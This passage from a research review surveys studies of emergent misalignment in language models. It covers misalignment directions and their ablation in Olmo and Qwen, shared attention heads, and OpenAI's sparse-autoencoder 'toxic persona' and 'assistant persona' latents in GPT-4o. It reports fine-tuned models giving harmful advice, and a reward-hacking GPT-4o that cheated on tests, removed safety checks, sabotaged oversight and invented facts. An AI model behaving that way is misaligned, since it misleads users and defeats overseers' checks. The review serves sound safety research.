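| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
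| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The directions for medical and financial advice are highly similar, which supports Soligo and colleagues' finding and extends it to another model family. But the direction for insecure code has almost nothing in common with the one for medical advice, even though both came from the same Olmo model.

The Qwen results suggest that the form of the training data strongly affects these directions. The directions from a model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on harmless but unpopular tastes have a cosine similarity of 0.80, as high as the similarities behind the convergence claim. Rewriting the tastes as code lowers the similarity to −0.12. Training on unpopular tastes in conversational form may make the model misaligned much as bad medical advice does, or the directions may partly capture a conversational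 manner common to both models' bad answers. Cosine similarities alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Li and colleagues then tried ablation at layer 32 of the Olmo model trained on medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled the rate of misalignment. If misalignment in general had a single direction, removing either version of it should have lowered that rate.

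The starting rate in this experiment was low, so the fall from 4.48% to 1.30% involves few bad answers. It was measured on the eight standard questions, and Li and colleagues also show that answers to these questions can be unstable. They added a few random tokens to the end of each question, which hardly changed its meaning, and sampled 30 answers to each altered version. In four misaligned models, the average evilness score for a question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100 across these versions. The rise to 15.28% is larger and harder to attribute to chance, and it is the evidence against a universal direction.

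The reason misalignment rose is less clear. The two directions are almost at right angles, so removing one leaves the other nearly intact. The medical model's normal activations may have a large component along the insecure-code direction, in which case setting it to zero would push the model into an unusual state. The experiment did not include removing a random direction at the same layer, which would have shown how easily any disturbance there makes this model misbehave. The result does show that removing a direction found in one misaligned model can make another more misaligned.

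Judge errors could also distort the means, because the judge determines which answers go into each one and agreed only moderately with human raters. Other language models agreed with the judge about equally well, so using a different one would probably do little to resolve this concern.

Random sorting errors should not by themselves turn a direction, however. If the judge puts a random fraction *ε* of the answers in each group into the wrong one, the expected difference of means becomes

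(1 − 2*ε*)(*μ*ₘᵢₛ − *μ*ₐₗ)

If a judge mislabels answers at random, the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers gets shorter but still points the same way. Errors that depend on the kind of answer are more harmful, because a judge that misreads short replies or replies in code would add a component for length or format to the direction. Small samples also make the means noisy, especially for models trained on insecure code, which tend to give fewer misaligned answers.

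### Training method and type of misbehaviour

The mismatch may also depend on the training method. The Olmo models trained on medical advice and insecure code were both fully fine-tuned, whereas Soligo and colleagues used low-rank adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with a rank-one adapter shifted its activations towards the misalignment direction, with a cosine of 0.17 between the shift and the direction. Full fine-tuning on the same data shifted them slightly away from it, with a cosine of −0.10.

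An Olmo model trained on insecure code with a small adapter might therefore have a direction closer to the medical one. Computing the cosines for such a model would be a simple test. Until then, it is unclear whether the low similarity for insecure code comes from the data, the training method or both.

Different datasets may also lead to different kinds of bad behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who observed that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations.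 A judge that scores all these behaviours as "misaligned" combines them into one mean. Two models' directions could then differ because the models do different bad things, even if both represent each behaviour in the same way.

Bakman and colleagues produced very narrow misbehaviour by fine-tuning small Qwen and Llama models on answers that were acceptable in their own context, such as advice to researchers to keep their data. The models then gave similar advice where it was inappropriate, for instance telling the makers of a mobile app to keep users' private data. Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion, and also produced it for gender equality, by training on animal breeding, and for physical safety, by training on descriptions of animals and soldiers doing dangerous things.

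Bakman and colleagues found that adding any one of the three directions to the original model produced misaligned answers, but the directions were nearly at right angles to one another. They see this as strong evidence against a single "evilness" vector in these models. The finding does not refute Soligo and colleagues, because the models were not broadly misaligned. At most 2% of their answers to the standard emergent-misalignment questions were misaligned.

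Bakman and colleagues' experiment is still a useful check on the method. If the difference of means gave similar vectors whenever a judge labelled some answers misaligned, the vectors for their three domains should have been similar too. The high cosines for medical, financial and sports advice must therefore come from something more specific. However, each of Bakman and colleagues' domains had its own test questions, which probably pushed the directions further apart.

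An early draft on the forum LessWrong, by the pseudonymous user Megasilverfist, suggests that broadly misaligned models vary too. It compares six directions from versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions from two models that different groups had trained on medical data had a cosine similarity of 0.853, and those from the financial and sports models had a similarity of 0.746. The average medical direction was at an angle of 100 degrees to the average direction for models trained on profanity and openly malicious answers.

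Different people trained the models for each group of data, so the draft cannot show how much of the separation comes from the data. In its steering tests, the profanity and malicious directions worked fairly well on the advice models, with a reported effectiveness of 57–64%, but the advice directions reached only 12–15% on the other group's models. Nearly orthogonal vectors can evidently still have similar effects on behaviour, which is a reason not to judge convergence by cosine similarity alone.

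### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues found that questions closer to the training data drew more evil answers, so they explain the spread of misalignment by a question's distance from that data. On this view, explaining why some unrelated questions produce bad answers and others don't doesn't require a single general direction.

They ran the original model on the training questions and averaged its activations at the last token of each to get a centre, *c*. For a test question with activation *x*, the distance was

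*d* = 1 − cos(*x*, *c*)

They then put each test question to the fine-tuned model and had the judge rate how evil the answer was. They sorted the questions by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and compared the groups' average evilness. This gave the average rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the pattern was not there before the harmful training.

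These correlations look stronger than predictions for single questions would, because averaging up to 20 answers removes much of the variation within each group and because Li and colleagues show the best layer for each model, although the pattern also appears at many other layers. They chose the 822 test questions partly because a small Qwen model with an evil system prompt had given harmful answers to them, so the questions suit the study but are not a random sample of what people ask a chatbot.

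Another difficulty is that questions near the advice datasets are more open-ended. A request for a recommendation leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues found a strong relation between distance and open-endedness for the medical, financial and sports data, but not for insecure code. Distance still predicted evilness for insecure code, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole effect. The choice of distance measure can also matter. For one Gemma model trained on insecure code, replacing cosine distance with straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation, because the straight-line measure mostly reflected the length of the activation vectors.

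Zhang and colleagues found that the original model's activations on the test questions could predict its alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, misalignment spread fairly evenly between subject areas but much less evenly between tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject was more misaligned when tutoring in other subjects than a model trained on harmful critiques was. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the form of the data matters, since changing the task usually changes the form of the question more than changing the subject does.

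Bakman and colleagues tested whether closeness causes misalignment to spread, rather than only correlating with it, by changing the closeness directly. While fine-tuning their models, they subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average activation from the activations of the training questions. This made the two sets less alike inside the model and substantially reduced misalignment in most cases. The models also learned the training answers less well. Their average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 after ordinary training, so some of the reduction in misalignment may come from weaker learning. The experiment also concerned narrow misalignment, and the intervention might be less effective against broad misalignment.

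Distance predicted evilness poorly when Li and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning. In three models, they paraphrased the eight standard questions or appended random tokens to them, and the correlation between distance and evilness ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. Correlations for the misalignment direction ranged from −0.06 to 0.69, so it did better in some cases but was unreliable overall.

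To improve on both, they fitted a new direction for each model. They subtracted the centre of the training data from the original model's activations on the 822 questions, then looked for the vector *w* that best predicted the evilness scores *y* of the fine-tuned model:

minimise (1/*n*) ‖*Xw* − *y*‖² + *α*‖*w*‖²

Here *X* holds the centred activations, *n* is the number of questions, and the second term keeps the vector from growing too large. The fitted direction had correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 with evilness on the altered questions. It can help predict how the misaligned model will respond to new wording. Researchers can fit it only after training that model and scoring hundreds of its answers, so developers cannot use it to foresee misalignment before training.

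The distance result is less direct evidence against a shared direction than Li and colleagues suggest. Distance predicts which questions will receive bad answers, while a misalignment direction describes how activations differ between bad and good answers. Two models could therefore share a direction and still give bad answers to different questions. The low cosine for insecure code and the ablation that made the medical model worse are stronger evidence against a universal direction.

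### Shared attention heads

Similar activations could come from different computations, so Haseeb and Tahir looked for parts of the network that several misaligned models have in common. They studied attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 36 layers with 16 heads each.

Haseeb and Tahir trained three versions of this model with rank-32 adapters, using the medical, financial and sports datasets. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23 from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the misaligned model into the original and measured the change

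*R* = cos(*h*ₚₐₜ𝚌ₕₑ𝒹, *u*) − cos(*h*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ, *u*)

where *h* is the activation at the last token of the question. A large value means that the head moves the original model towards the misalignment direction.

They ranked the 368 heads before layer 23 in this way and kept the top five for each model. Three heads appeared in all three lists, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. Random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, but even random lists drawn from only the 96 heads in those layers would share about 0.01 heads on average.

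Haseeb and Tahir next replaced the five selected heads' outputs with those of the original model while each misaligned model wrote its answers. As a control, they made ten similar replacements of the outputs of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Training data | No replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
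| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment in the financial and sports models. The effect was weaker in the medical model, where the 95% interval for the difference from random heads was 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. The replacements did not make the answers less coherent, and the models' scores on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one question.

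These replacements used each model's own five heads, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from the three that all the models share. Haseeb and Tahir tested the shared heads separately by swapping their outputs between misaligned models. They measured *S*, how much a model prefers a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one, and calculated the share of the heads' normal effect that another model's heads could reproduce:

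recovery = (*S*ₛ𝓌ₐₚₚₑ𝒹 − *S*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ) / (*S*ₒ𝓌ₙ − *S*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ)

The three terms are the preference with the other model's heads, with the original model's heads and with the misaligned model's own heads. A recovery of 1 means that the borrowed heads have the same effect as the misaligned model's own. Average recovery ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model. The shared heads therefore seem partly interchangeable, at least when the model reads a fixed answer. The experiment did not test whether they have the same effect when the model writes its own answer.

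Haseeb and Tahir's study is small. They trained each model only once and used the same nine questions for the replacement and swapping tests. They also computed every model's directions from the same answer pairs, all written by the medical model. This shared text makes the directions more likely to agree, although the heads' outputs still come from separately trained adapters.

All three training sets consist of harmful advice, so the study extends the convergence claim to components only for the kind of data where the evidence was already strong. That evidence is limited to models that start from the same weights and learn from harmful data in a similar advice or chat format. Their misalignment directions are very similar, and removing one model's direction can suppress misalignment in another. The evidence does not support a single direction for all emergent misalignment, so a monitor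 built from a model trained on bad medical advice could miss a model trained on insecure code. A developer who tried to repair a model by ablating a direction taken from another could also increase its misalignment, as happened in Olmo.

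## Sparse-autoencoder analysis of GPT-4o inside OpenAI

A misalignment direction can also capture the topic and tone of the answers, and the direction alone does not show which part causes the harm. In 2025, OpenAI researchers split the internal effect of fine-tuning into parts that they could label and test one at a time. They studied GPT-4o, whose activations outside researchers cannot read.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

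A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained separately from the language model to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers call each learned direction, together with its strength, a latent.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version that OpenAI uses. An encoder matrix *E* turns the activation *x* into a list of strengths *z*, one per latent, and sets all but the *k* largest to zero:

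*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*))

A decoder matrix *D* then rebuilds the activation:

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b* = *b* + Σ *zᵢdᵢ*

Here *b* is a learned offset and *dᵢ*, the *i*-th column of *D*, is the direction of latent *i*. If only latents 7 and 20 are active, with strengths 3 and 1.5, the rebuilt activation is *b* + 3*d*₇ + 1.5*d*₂₀. Training adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* to reduce the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

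Training doesn't specify what the autoencoder's latents should mean. Researchers hope that, because only a few latents are active for each token, each one will correspond to a recognisable concept, and they check this by reading the texts that activate it most. This check can mislead them. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it responds to "stop" would fit all of those cases but be far too broad.

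The reconstruction also loses information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. A search through the latents will miss any cause of misbehaviour that lies in the part of the activations the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

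To study emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active at any token. They trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. They then applied it unchanged to the chat version of GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on bad data. Because the autoencoder was not trained on the fine-tuned model, it has no latent for anything fine-tuning created from scratch.

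### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning is called model diffing. Wang and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 test prompts, and average each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The change for latent *i* is Δ*ᵢ* = mean *zᵢ*(fine-tuned) − mean *zᵢ*(original).
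2. Rank the latents by Δ*ᵢ* and keep those that rose most.
3. Steer with each remaining latent. One that matters should make the original model misaligned when researchers add its direction, and make the fine-tuned model less misaligned when they subtract it.
4. Interpret the latents that pass, mainly by reading the documents that activate them most.

The decoder only adds up directions, so the sum Σ Δ*ᵢdᵢ* equals the difference between the two models' average reconstructed activations. Model diffing with an autoencoder therefore splits a difference of means into pieces small enough to test separately. The difference here is between two models rather than between bad and good answers.

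Wang and colleagues averaged the ranking over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice in different fields and one on insecure code. A single misaligned model would have been enough to identify the most relevant latents. Each latent's number is its place in the averaged ranking, so latent #10 rose tenth most.

The ranking cut 2.1 million latents to 1,000 candidates. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of them at one fixed strength, adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For every latent, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Without such a limit, a latent could look powerful merely because the researchers had pushed the model harder. The ten strongest latents made up the final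 set:

| Latent | Label | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice that encourages reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
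| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from various franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down what happens in them |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

None of the nine latents that rose most made the final ten. A large rise in activation therefore seems to be weak evidence that a latent causes misalignment, and Wang and colleagues relied mainly on the steering test to find the latents that do. They still needed the ranking to limit how many latents they steered, because each trial required sampling and grading a new set of answers.

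### The toxic persona and the sarcasm latents

Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment, and Wang and colleagues examined it in several ways before naming it. In web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a transcript of German airmen of the Second World War laughing about attacking buildings and crowds. In chats, it activates on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

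Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without limits, while others disguise a harmful request, for instance as historical research. Latent #10 distinguishes the two. Wang and colleagues scored each prompt by the latent's peak activation and measured the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). For character-based jailbreaks, the AUROC was 0.96 against harmless prompts and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. This tests the latent's label better than a few striking passages would, because it covers thousands of prompts and includes negative cases that resemble the positive ones.

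When steered to increase the activation of latent #10, GPT-4o writes like a comically evil character. Asked to design a religion, it proposed one built on power over others. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latent represents a character with consistent traits rather than any single trait, and they call it the "toxic persona" latent.

Most of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 responds to long passages of sarcastic advice, #31 to reports of someone else's sarcasm, and #55 to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. In chat data, all three respond most to instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant. Their directions are more similar than those of random latents but far from identical. A model trained on terrible advice about cars may therefore draw partly on pre-training text in which the author gave terrible advice as a joke.

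### What steering did

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and more so at higher strengths. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better, and the other nine latents had the same two effects. Wang and colleagues had picked these latents from 1,000 candidates for their effect on the original model, so a few could have ranked highest partly by luck. But luck would not explain why subtracting the same latents also reduces misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data.

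OpenAI's research summary *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting latent #10 almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code but not after training on bad legal information. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also sometimes made answers incoherent or ended them abruptly. OpenAI describes adding one vector as a "blunt instrument" because fine-tuning can change behaviour more subtly.

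Different latents produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with the sarcasm-and-satire latent could cause factual errors. Misaligned models also differ in which latents are active. Training on obviously wrong advice raised the activation of #31 and #55, while training on subtly wrong advice raised that of the understatement latent, #249. Models with a more active #55 gave more absurd answers, which is consistent with the effect of steering with #55, though Wang and colleagues trained only one model per dataset for that comparison. No misaligned model behaved just like GPT-4o steered with any single latent.

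The GPT-4o results bear on whether misalignment has one direction or several. The toxic persona latent was active in every emergently misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, even though the model trained on insecure code had the most unusual combination of latents. Two models could therefore share an important component while their total activation shifts point in quite different directions. This might explain the nearly orthogonal directions that Li and colleagues found for medical advice and insecure code in Olmo, but the GPT-4o results alone are not enough to infer that.

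### Why narrow training would strengthen a persona

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas during pre-training because it has to predict text by many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on wrong answers favors any change that makes those answers more likely, and strengthening an existing malicious or mocking persona is one such change. That persona also affects the model's other behavior, so the model behaves badly even on questions that the training data didn't cover.

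If this is right, turning up latent #10 should help a model fit the bad data even before any training. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with the latent and measured its loss, which is lower when the model assigns the training answers higher probability. The loss fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Training on incorrect advice could therefore reduce the loss by activating the latent.

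They also tried to distinguish wrong advice from correct advice by how much steering changed the loss. The area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 examples. Random guessing would score about the share of positive cases on this measure, and that share may have been well above half because each field had two wrong versions and one correct one. The method is promising for screening data before training, but these scores are less impressive than the same figures would be as an AUROC.

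Wang and colleagues also found evidence for this account in model outputs. They used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before its answer. The misaligned versions sometimes wrote that they should answer as a "bad boy" or as "AntiGPT", and they referred to such characters on more prompts than versions rewarded for correct answers. A reward is a single number per answer and carries far less information than a set of written examples. Wang and colleagues reason that the model could hardly have learned a whole malicious character from rewards, so it probably already had one.

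The effect also does not depend on weakening safety training. A "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary version.

Steering with latent #10 makes factually wrong advice more probable but does not make the model give more factually wrong answers. Both can be true because an answer can become more likely and still be unlikely. Still, the result suggests that the toxic persona is only part of what the model learns from bad advice. The sarcasm latents may account for some of the rest. Wang and colleagues say their understanding of how the latents produce behaviour is limited, and they suggest tracing the computation between latents.

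### A warning before the score rises

These findings all concern models already known from their answers to be misaligned. Wang and colleagues also asked whether the latents could be used to detect misalignment when a model's answers look fine.

The rise in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones among those analysed. For the most relevant latents, activations on a single test prompt were enough to classify a model accurately, and prompts from the misalignment test worked better than unrelated instructions. This is partly to be expected, because the latents came from a search for differences between misaligned models and the original. Tests on models that looked aligned were more informative.

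In one of these tests, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared on the behavioural test when 75% of the examples were incorrect for insecure code, and when 25% were incorrect for subtly wrong health advice. In both cases, the toxic persona latent rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect and the misalignment score was still 0%.

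The other test concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples of cheating on programming tasks by changing or skipping the tests or hard-coding the expected results. This model also scored 0% for misalignment. But latent #10 was more active in it than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

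These two results are the strongest evidence in the work on emergent misalignment that a model's internals can reveal something its outputs do not show. In both, an internal measure had already changed when the standard test of the model's answers found no misalignment. In the studies of small adapters and shared directions, researchers already knew from the answers that their models were misaligned, and the internals helped explain the misalignment. The reward-hacking model is the stronger case because researchers chose latent #10 without using that model, and its training data taught a different kind of misbehaviour.

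But only one test found nothing wrong in the outputs. On other tests, Wang and colleagues found that the reward-hacking GPT-4o more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal, and invented facts about events after its training data ended. A tester who had thought of these scenarios could have found the problems without access to activations. In the mixtures with insecure code, the score on a test for vulnerable code also rose above its normal level before the general misalignment score did. The latent's advantage is that it responded without anyone having to guess what to test for.

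The rise in the toxic persona latent (#10) was a sign that something was wrong with the reward-hacking model, but other latents were a better guide to what the model had learned. In a preliminary repeat of the model-diffing procedure, a latent for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on sabotage of oversight, and a latent for deception had the second-largest effect on confident answers to questions the model lacked the tools to answer. The toxic persona latent increased sabotage and the invention of facts, but not confident answers to such questions.

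A developer who wanted to use the latent as an alarm would need to know its false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues do not report one. Measuring it would require a fixed threshold and a large new set of harmless fine-tunes. In the 5% result, the latent correctly indicated bad data, but if the resulting model was harmless, an alarm about the model would have been false.

It is also unclear which kinds of misalignment the latent would miss. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, latent #10 was not very active in some versions that gave answers the judge rated as misaligned. One version, trained on harmless Python functions, gave 2% misaligned and 8% incoherent answers, including a suggestion to urinate on one's own lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour. Wang and colleagues think this was a different effect, tied to incoherence, because the misalignment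 rate fell below 1% once they excluded the less coherent models. The latent's low activity may well have been appropriate in these cases, but it could be just as low for a more serious kind of misalignment that did not resemble a toxic character.

Finding the latents had also required a test that showed the misbehaviour, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking without one, using only 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who read descriptions of the top 100 would have come across all four. However, two of the original ten latents were not in the top 1,000, and without a behavioural test that person would still have to guess which of the 100 mattered.

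### Realigning GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Correct health advice, though unrelated to programming, lowered the score to 0.5% after 35 steps of four examples each. They call this emergent realignment because good behaviour, like misalignment, spread beyond the subject of the training data.

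On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model realigned with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with health advice. Training on another subject seems to suppress the broad misalignment but leave more of the tendency to write insecure code.

During realignment with health advice, the toxic persona latent became less active but did not return to its starting level, even though the misalignment score fell almost to zero. A developer who looked only at that score might consider the model repaired.

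Wang and colleagues claim that light fine-tuning corrects this type of misalignment, not that it would correct others. How quickly it works may depend on details of the data, since Rao and colleagues found that rapid realignment in a Qwen model largely disappeared once they matched the length of the answers.

### Latents that fall

The original ranking selected latents whose activity rose, so it could not find any that fine-tuning had switched off. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported the opposite search in the same autoencoder. It took the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice and tested whether adding one back would make the misaligned models behave well.

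Steering with several latents reduced the models' misalignment, and many of these latents relate to answering questions or giving advice. The most effective was latent #−1, so numbered because its activity had fallen the most. Steering with it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherence below 1%. Every other latent that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent.

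OpenAI calls #−1 the "assistant persona" latent. In web text, it activates on instructions and explanations written for consumers in a tone much like ChatGPT's. In a conversation, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens an assistant message, where it is also the most active latent. GPT-5 described the model's answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when the researchers turned the latent down, and as clear, neutral and practical when they turned it up.

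Turning up most of the falling latents repairs a misaligned model, but turning them down in the original GPT-4o often produces little misalignment, unlike turning up the toxic persona. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protective. Losing some of its usual assistant character does not by itself make a model malicious, but it may make the model more likely to adopt another character.

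This suggests that fine-tuning on bad advice weakens the default persona as well as strengthening a bad one, and OpenAI speculates that learning any new persona works this way. Also monitoring the assistant latent for a fall could therefore reveal a shift towards another character, even if nobody knows which latent represents that character. However, harmless role-play would presumably lower the assistant latent too, and OpenAI reports no test of it as a warning sign.

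### Replacing activation differences with attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, another follow-up from the same month, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) address a weakness of the first ranking, in which the latents that rose most were not those that caused misalignment. They give two reasons for replacing activation differences as the ranking method. A latent can change a lot without affecting the behaviour in question, so a shortlist based on change may leave out the real causes. The comparison also requires two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that does not, which an investigator may not have.

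Their method draws up the shortlist using only the misbehaving model. They sample answers to the same prompt until they have a bad one and an acceptable one. They then estimate how much each latent contributed to the bad answer. The direct way would be to set the activation along the latent's direction *dᵢ* to its average value and see how much the model's loss *L* on that answer rises. A large rise would mean the latent had made the answer more likely. But this would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents.

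Attribution replaces these runs with a straight-line approximation. Let *a* be the activation at one token of the prompt, *ā* the average activation over many prompts, and *g* the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as *a* changes. Along the direction *dᵢ*, the loss changes at the rate *g*·*dᵢ*. Moving to the average value changes the activation by (*ā* − *a*)·*dᵢ*. Multiplying the two gives the estimated rise in loss:

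*δᵢ* = −(*g*·*dᵢ*)((*a* − *ā*)·*dᵢ*)

Suppose the rate is −0.2, so the latent makes the bad answer more likely, and the activation along it is 5 where the average is 1. Then *δ* = −(−0.2) × 4 = 0.8, so removing the excess would raise the loss by about 0.8. A latent that could strongly promote the answer but is at its average value scores zero. This is why Dupre la Tour and Mossing use attribution rather than the gradient alone, which would also find latents that could have caused the answer but didn't.

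They average the scores over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the acceptable answer's score from the bad answer's, and average the differences over many pairs. The subtraction removes much of what the two answers share, such as their subject. The approximation is poor where the gradient changes quickly, so they still check the top 100 latents by steering.

In the first of two case studies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. More of the top 100 latents chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than of the top 100 chosen by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. The second case study used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, and attribution again produced the better shortlist. Dupre la Tour and Mossing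 expect attribution's advantage to grow after broader training, when more latents change for unrelated reasons.

In both studies, the same latent had the largest effect of any on the shortlist. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. It responds to emotionally charged political argument and produces aggressive and extreme language when used for steering, so they call it the "provocative" latent. They do not relate it to the toxic persona latent, and it is unclear whether the two describe much the same thing. Because the label refers to a style, the latent's effect on misalignment may be overstated. An automated judge may tend to rate violent language as misaligned whatever the model's apparent aims.

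Attribution can produce the shortlist without a second model, but someone must still know what misbehaviour to look for and supply examples of bad and acceptable answers. The method therefore helps explain misbehaviour that has already appeared in outputs. For the early warning that Wang and colleagues had in mind, the older method of comparing activations remains more relevant.

### What made the case easy, and what outsiders can check

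Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a model could grade it, and prompts from Betley and colleagues brought it out without extensive sampling. The fine-tuning was short, so the models before and after it were similar enough for one autoencoder to work on both. Longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn latents from two models jointly. The bad data was also so narrow, and its effect so pronounced, that misalignment was probably among the most conspicuous internal changes. In an ordinary training run, it would be harder to pick out from everything else the model was learning.

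The results hold across different training data, at least within GPT-4o, since the same latents worked for models trained on advice in eight fields and on insecure code. They are much weaker evidence about other training methods, because the autoencoder results all come from GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on o3-mini, whose chains of thought they read.

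Outsiders can repeat some parts of the work but not the central ones:

| Ingredient | Available outside OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Weights and activations of GPT-4o, including the helpful-only and fine-tuned versions | No |
| The 2.1-million-latent autoencoder | No |
| The pre-training text used to train it | No |
| Web text and chat conversations used to interpret the latents | Yes, from open datasets |
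| Test prompts and grading instructions | Yes |
| Synthetic training datasets and the code that generates them | Yes |

OpenAI had earlier released autoencoders for the small open model GPT-2, code for training new ones, and a viewer for the latents of its GPT-4 autoencoder. None of these lets anyone measure latent #10 in a misaligned GPT-4o. While the fine-tuning service remained open, a customer could use the released datasets to make such a model and confirm that its answers were bad. But only OpenAI's own measurements support the claim that the latent's activation rises before the answers go bad.

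OpenAI directs outside researchers to the open-weight models of Turner and colleagues. Other researchers have since tried the same kind of analysis on open models, in papers including *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026).

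## Persona analyses repeated on open-weight models

According to OpenAI's persona account, a model learns many characters during pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. If language models in general work this way, the same should happen in open-weight models. Outside researchers have repeated much of the analysis on such models. Their results support most of what OpenAI found about individual latents but do not establish how much of a model's misbehaviour the personas explain.

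### The autoencoder comparison in four models

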